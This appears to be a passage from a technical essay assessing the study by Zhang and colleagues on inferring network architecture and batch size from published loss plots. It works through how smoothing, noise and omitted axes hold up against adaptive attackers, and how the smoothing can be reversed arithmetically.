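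$$u_t = wu_{t-1} + (1-w)L_t, \qquad u_0 = 0, \qquad L^*_t = \frac{u_t}{1-w^t}$$

Here is what each formula does to four losses:

| Version | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original losses | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues' TensorBoard formula, $w$ = 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.36 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| TensorBoard's corrected formula, $w$ = 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
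| Sliding window, size 2 | 1.367 | 0.967 | 0.85 | 0.8 |

At a weight of 0.2, the two TensorBoard formulas nearly agree, so it hardly matters which one the experiments used. At higher weights, they differ greatly. If the jitter in each loss is independent of the rest, the variance formula in Movellan's *A Quickie on Exponential Smoothing* implies that TensorBoard's smoothing removes about 84% of the jitter at a weight of 0.95. The study's formula would remove only 5%, because it would mostly replace each loss with the previous one. It can't remove more than 29% at any weight.

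Zhang and colleagues conclude that TensorBoard smoothing is ineffective, but they tested only a light setting, which removes about 18% of the jitter. Nobody has reported how well the attack works against a smoothing weight of 0.95.

Heavy smoothing also misleads readers. On a steadily falling curve, TensorBoard's smoothed value lags by $w/(1-w)$ records. That is a quarter of a record at $w = 0.2$ but 19 records at $w = 0.95$, or almost four passes through the data at five records per pass. In *Uniform Smoothing Is Better Than Exponential Smoothing*, morganredding objects to this bias and complains that readers can no longer tell signal from noise. The lag of a plain average over a fixed window is easier to understand.

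### Results against an unprepared attacker

The first tests used attack models trained only on undefended plots. The distance in the last column is the square root of the summed squared differences between the original and plotted losses.

| Defence | Attack accuracy, axes | Attack accuracy, no axes | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 76.2% | 0 |
| Gaussian noise | 48.5% | 48.4% | 1.211 |
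| TensorBoard smoothing | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.310 |
| Sliding window | 44.5% | 57.1% | 0.827 |

Zhang and colleagues prefer sliding-window smoothing, which lowered the attack's accuracy by 42 percentage points on plots with axes and left the curve looking much the same.

The attack on windowed plots did surprisingly better when the axes were missing. The four losses above suggest a reason. The window lowers the highest plotted value from 2.0 to 1.37, so plotting software that fits the axis to the data would choose a different range and tick labels. An attack model that had learned to use the axis would then misread it. Without axes, the two curves look alike because the software stretches them to the same height, and the first drop makes up 67% of the total fall in the original and 71% in the windowed version.

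An attacker who suspected smoothing could crop the axes out of a screenshot and switch to the attack model for plots without axes. This would raise accuracy from 44.5% to about 57% with no retraining, so the 44.5% figure overstates the protection that smoothing gives.

### What the distance leaves out

The distance is a rough measure of the harm to readers. It grows with the number of recorded losses, and Zhang and colleagues don't state how many their standard networks had. A distance of 1.211 would mean a typical error of about 0.10 per loss if there were 150 losses, but about 0.16 if there were 60.

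The distance also weights all errors equally. On a steadily falling curve, the sliding window plots each loss one record early, which adds to the distance, though a shift of a fifth of a pass would hardly mislead anyone. Noise can mislead readers more, because it changes the gap between training and test loss, which they use to judge overfitting. Zhang and colleagues point to a noisy plot where the training loss is well above the test loss at around the 15th record, which is not the case in the original curve.

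If the true test loss is 0.1 above the true training loss, and both have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.14. The test loss then appears below the training loss at about 24% of the records where both are plotted.

Smoothing can also distort the gap between the training and test curves if it averages the same number of records for each. The training loss had five records per pass and the test loss had one, so a window of three records moves a falling training curve earlier by a fifth of a pass and a falling test curve earlier by a whole pass. Smoothing both over the same stretch of training avoids the problem. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they did this, but they judged that their windowed curves still showed overfitting accurately.

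The distances also suggest that the program may have averaged two losses instead of three. Averaging each loss with the next one moves a point by half the difference between them, while the study's TensorBoard formula moves a point by a fifth of such a difference. A two-loss window would therefore give 2.5 times the distance of TensorBoard smoothing on any curve. A three-loss window would give about 2.9 times the distance on a curve of pure jitter and 5 times on a steady fall. The reported distances differ by a factor of 2.7. This mistake is easy to make in Python, where a range from $t$ to $t+2$ leaves out its endpoint. If the program did average two losses, a true three-loss window might protect slightly better than the table indicates.

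### Attacks trained on smoothed plots

Zhang and colleagues then gave the attacker knowledge of the defences. They trained the attack model on undefended plots together with plots from both kinds of smoothing:

| Target plots | Axes, original attack | Axes, adaptive attack | No axes, original attack | No axes, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 86.8% | 89.5% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| TensorBoard smoothing | 81.1% | 89.6% | 65.2% | 67.7% |
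| Sliding window | 44.5% | 84.1% | 57.1% | 59.2% |

When plots include axes, the defences mostly fail. TensorBoard smoothing gives no protection against the adaptive attack, and the window defence lowers its accuracy by only about five points. The adaptive attack also did slightly better on undefended plots. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smoothed plots may have given it more varied examples to learn from.

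When the plots had no axes, retraining raised the attacker's accuracy by only about two percentage points on either kind of smoothed plot. Even after retraining, accuracy was 59.2% on plots smoothed with the window, compared with 77.5% on undefended plots. With 750 targets, that difference is several times larger than sampling error. By Fano's inequality, the guesses contain at least 0.66 bits of information about the architecture for plots smoothed with the window and at least 1.29 bits for undefended plots.

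The claim in the study's abstract that its defences "can still be bypassed by adaptive attacks" is fair for plots with axes but too strong for plots without them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the adaptive attack's small gains on plots without axes to the defences being less effective there in the first place. This doesn't fit TensorBoard smoothing, which lowered the original attack's accuracy by 11 points without axes and about 6 with them. It also doesn't explain why the adaptive attack stayed so far below its accuracy on undefended plots.

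Omitting the axes and applying the smoothing window therefore gives a developer the strongest protection measured against an adaptive attacker, but the attacker still succeeds 59.2% of the time, three and a half times the rate for guessing. This result comes from one particular attack, which classified the smoothed pictures as they were. An attacker could instead try to remove the smoothing first.

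Zhang and colleagues report no adaptive attack on Gaussian noise, which they had already rejected because it distorted the curves. The 48.5% in the earlier table is therefore the accuracy of an attack that was not trained on noisy curves. It probably overstates how well the defence works, since training on noisy examples made the attack on t-SNE plots much more accurate.

### Undoing the smoothing

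An attacker who knows the averaging rule can often recover the original losses with simple arithmetic. Take the windowed values from the example: 1.367, 0.967, 0.85 and 0.8. No losses follow the last one, so its plotted value is the original loss, 0.8. The attacker then works backwards:

- The third value averages two losses, so the third loss is 2 × 0.85 − 0.8 = 0.9.
- The second value averages three, so the second loss is 3 × 0.967 − 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.2.
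- The first loss is 3 × 1.367 − 1.2 − 0.9 = 2.0.

For all but the last two records, the rule is

$$L_t = 3L^*_t - L_{t+1} - L_{t+2}$$

The attacker can undo the averaging without the axes. An average of losses is plotted at the average of their heights, whatever the scale, so the same steps work on pixel heights. If one unit of loss is 120 pixels tall and zero is at the bottom of the image, the windowed points are at heights of 164, 116, 102 and 96. The calculation turns these into 240, 144, 108 and 96, which match the shape of the original curve exactly. Moving the zero line would raise or lower all four by the same amount.

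The attacker could then redraw the recovered curve in the usual style and feed it to an attack model trained on undefended plots. If the recovery were perfect, the attack on plots without axes would return to its undefended accuracy of 76% to 78%. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this.

Exact smoothed values contain as much information about the architecture as the original loss values. Smoothing can't add information, by the data-processing inequality, and it can't remove any because the attacker can reverse the calculation.

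A developer might try to block the calculation by plotting only the points whose windows are complete, which leaves out the last two points. The attacker would then have to guess the last two losses, but a wrong guess causes only limited error. In the example, only 1.367 and 0.967 would remain. If the attacker guessed 0.85 for both of the last two losses, the calculation would give 1.2 for the second loss, which is correct, and 2.05 for the first, which is 0.05 too high. On a longer curve, the errors repeat every three records without growing. Losses usually change little at the end of a run, so they are fairly easy to guess.

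TensorBoard smoothing is easier still to undo. With the study's formula, the attacker starts from the first loss, which smoothing leaves unchanged, and works forwards:

$$L_t = \frac{L^*_t - wL_{t-1}}{1-w}$$

An attacker can recover the raw losses from TensorBoard's smoothed values in the same way, by multiplying each plotted value by $1-w^t$ to get $u_t$ and then calculating $L_t = (u_t - wu_{t-1})/(1-w)$.

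Some figures include the unsmoothed curve, so a reader doesn't need to reverse the smoothing. Weights & Biases plots show this curve by default, as a faint line behind the smoothed one. A developer who exports a plot without turning that line off publishes the unsmoothed data too.

### How pixels limit the recovery

The calculation needs accurate readings, but a reading from a screenshot can be wrong by about 0.004 if the axis runs from 0 to 2.5 over 300 pixels. Undoing the smoothing window multiplies and combines these errors. In the four-loss example, the last loss could be wrong by 0.004, the third by 0.013, the second by 0.021 and the first by 0.029.

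On longer curves the errors partly cancel, but they still build up towards the start. If rounding errors are independent, the error in a loss that lies $n$ records before the end has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{6n} \times \frac{\text{pixel size}}{\sqrt{12}}$$

For a run with 150 records, this comes to about 0.07 for the earliest losses. An attacker could still see the loss fall from 2.0 to 1.2, but not the fine jitter. This is a problem for the attacker because the original attack model relied mostly on the first ten records, where recovery is worst.

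With TensorBoard's formula, by contrast, each recovered loss depends on just two plotted values, so errors don't build up along the curve. Once the start-up correction is negligible, the largest possible error is $(1+w)/(1-w)$ times the reading error. That factor is 1.5 at a weight of 0.2 and 39 at a weight of 0.95. At the higher weight, each loss recovered from a screenshot could be off by 0.16. Heavy smoothing can therefore destroy detail in a screenshot that light smoothing leaves almost intact.

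None of this protects a vector figure, because its coordinates are usually precise enough to make these errors negligible. A developer who relies on smoothing should publish the curve as a small bitmap, even though it will look less sharp.

The attacker also needs to see each record separately, which they can't do from a screenshot if many records share each column of pixels. They must also know the smoothing rule. Captions sometimes state it, and if not, the attacker can try a few common settings and see which gives a believable curve.

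### Averaging out the noise

Gaussian noise has an advantage over smoothing because an attacker who does not know the random numbers cannot subtract the noise exactly, and can only reduce it by averaging.

As with noisy t-SNE coordinates, averaging $m$ independently noised versions of the same curve divides the noise by $\sqrt{m}$, so the developer should reuse the same noisy losses in every figure.

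An attacker with only one version of the curve can average neighbouring records. Late in training the loss is nearly flat, so averaging 25 records removes 80% of the noise and changes little else. In the first few records the loss falls steeply, so averaging would blur the fall along with the noise. Noise therefore protects best at the start of the curve, which is also the part the attack model relied on most.

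Honest readers can't remove the noise any more than an attacker can, which makes it harder for them to see how quickly the network learned or whether its loss spiked early on. If the caption doesn't mention the noise, they may mistake it for unstable training.

A developer could also add a little noise to the losses and then smooth the result. An attacker who undid the smoothing would recover only the noisy losses, and the published curve would look cleaner than with noise alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this combination.

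### Hiding the batch size

All of these tests measured how well the defences hide the architecture, although loss curves reveal the batch size and the optimiser even more reliably. No published result shows how well noise or smoothing hides either of them.

There is some reason to expect smoothing to do badly with the batch size. Suppose the loss above its floor shrinks by a factor $g$ from each record to the next, as in the one-weight network. The three-loss window turns an excess of $x$ into

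$$\frac{x + gx + g^2x}{3} = \frac{1+g+g^2}{3}\,x$$

The fraction is the same at every record until the last two, so the smoothed curve starts lower but falls at the same rate. If the attack model infers the batch size from how fast the loss falls per pass, the window doesn't remove that evidence. Real loss curves don't follow such a simple pattern, but averaging over less than one pass would probably not hide an eightfold difference in the number of weight updates.

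### Publishing less

Instead of altering the losses, a developer can leave something out:

| Option | Tested on loss plots? | What readers can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| Omit the axes | Yes | The size of the losses and the length of the run |
| Plot fewer points | No | What happened within each pass |
| Cut the early part | No | How fast the network learned at first |
| Withhold the plot | No need | Convergence and overfitting |

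Omitting the axes helps to hide the architecture but hardly helps to hide the batch size, and it makes the plot much less useful to readers. They can still see whether the loss levelled off and whether the test loss rose while the training loss fell, but they can't compare the final loss with another paper's.

Plotting fewer points looks like a more promising way to hide the batch size, but five records per pass can still leave a visible difference. In the one-weight network with a learning rate of 0.1 and 20,000 training photographs, the first record comes after about 62 steps at a batch size of 64, when the excess loss has almost vanished. At a batch size of 512 it comes after about 8 steps, with 18.5% of the excess remaining. If the loss starts at 0.5 and the axis runs from 0 to 0.5 over 300 pixels, the curves are about 55 pixels apart at that record.

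If the loss is recorded only once per pass, both runs have nearly reached their floors by the first record, and their curves are less than a fifth of a pixel apart. A real network also learns some features slowly, so some difference would remain. Readers checking for overfitting would still lose little, since the test loss was recorded only once per pass anyway. Plotting fewer points reduced the attack's accuracy on t-SNE plots, but nobody has published the equivalent test for loss curves.

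Cutting the first two passes would remove the part of the curve that the heat maps highlighted. But the attacker could train a new attack model on curves cut in the same way, and that model might use other evidence in what remains. Cutting could even help the attacker. If the remaining losses lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and the software stretches them to fill a 300-pixel frame, one pixel represents 0.0007 instead of 0.008. This could reveal jitter too small to see in the full plot, and jitter depends partly on the batch size. The developer can avoid this by keeping the original axis range, which leaves most of the frame empty.

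Withholding the plot stops this leak completely, but readers then have to take the developer's word that training converged. For academic authors, it is better to publish the plot and state the hyperparameters in the text.

Companies that train large language models have mostly chosen to withhold their pretraining losses. Kaplan writes that "labs rarely share this kind of data", even though a pretraining loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be. A few days before Anthropic published its losses, Mowshowitz urged it to do so. He argued that the numbers needn't be comparable between companies at first, because the change in loss within one family of models matters most. A curve without a usable scale would be enough to show that change, but not to compare losses between companies.

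Readers can still make guesses when a company publishes very little. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) combined the labels on OpenAI's loss chart with public remarks about the company's models. gw suggests, without claiming certainty, that there was a gap of five to six months between the model known as Spud and GPT-6.2, with a few overlapping increases in scale along the way. Neither noise nor smoothing would have prevented this guess, because it relied on names and dates.
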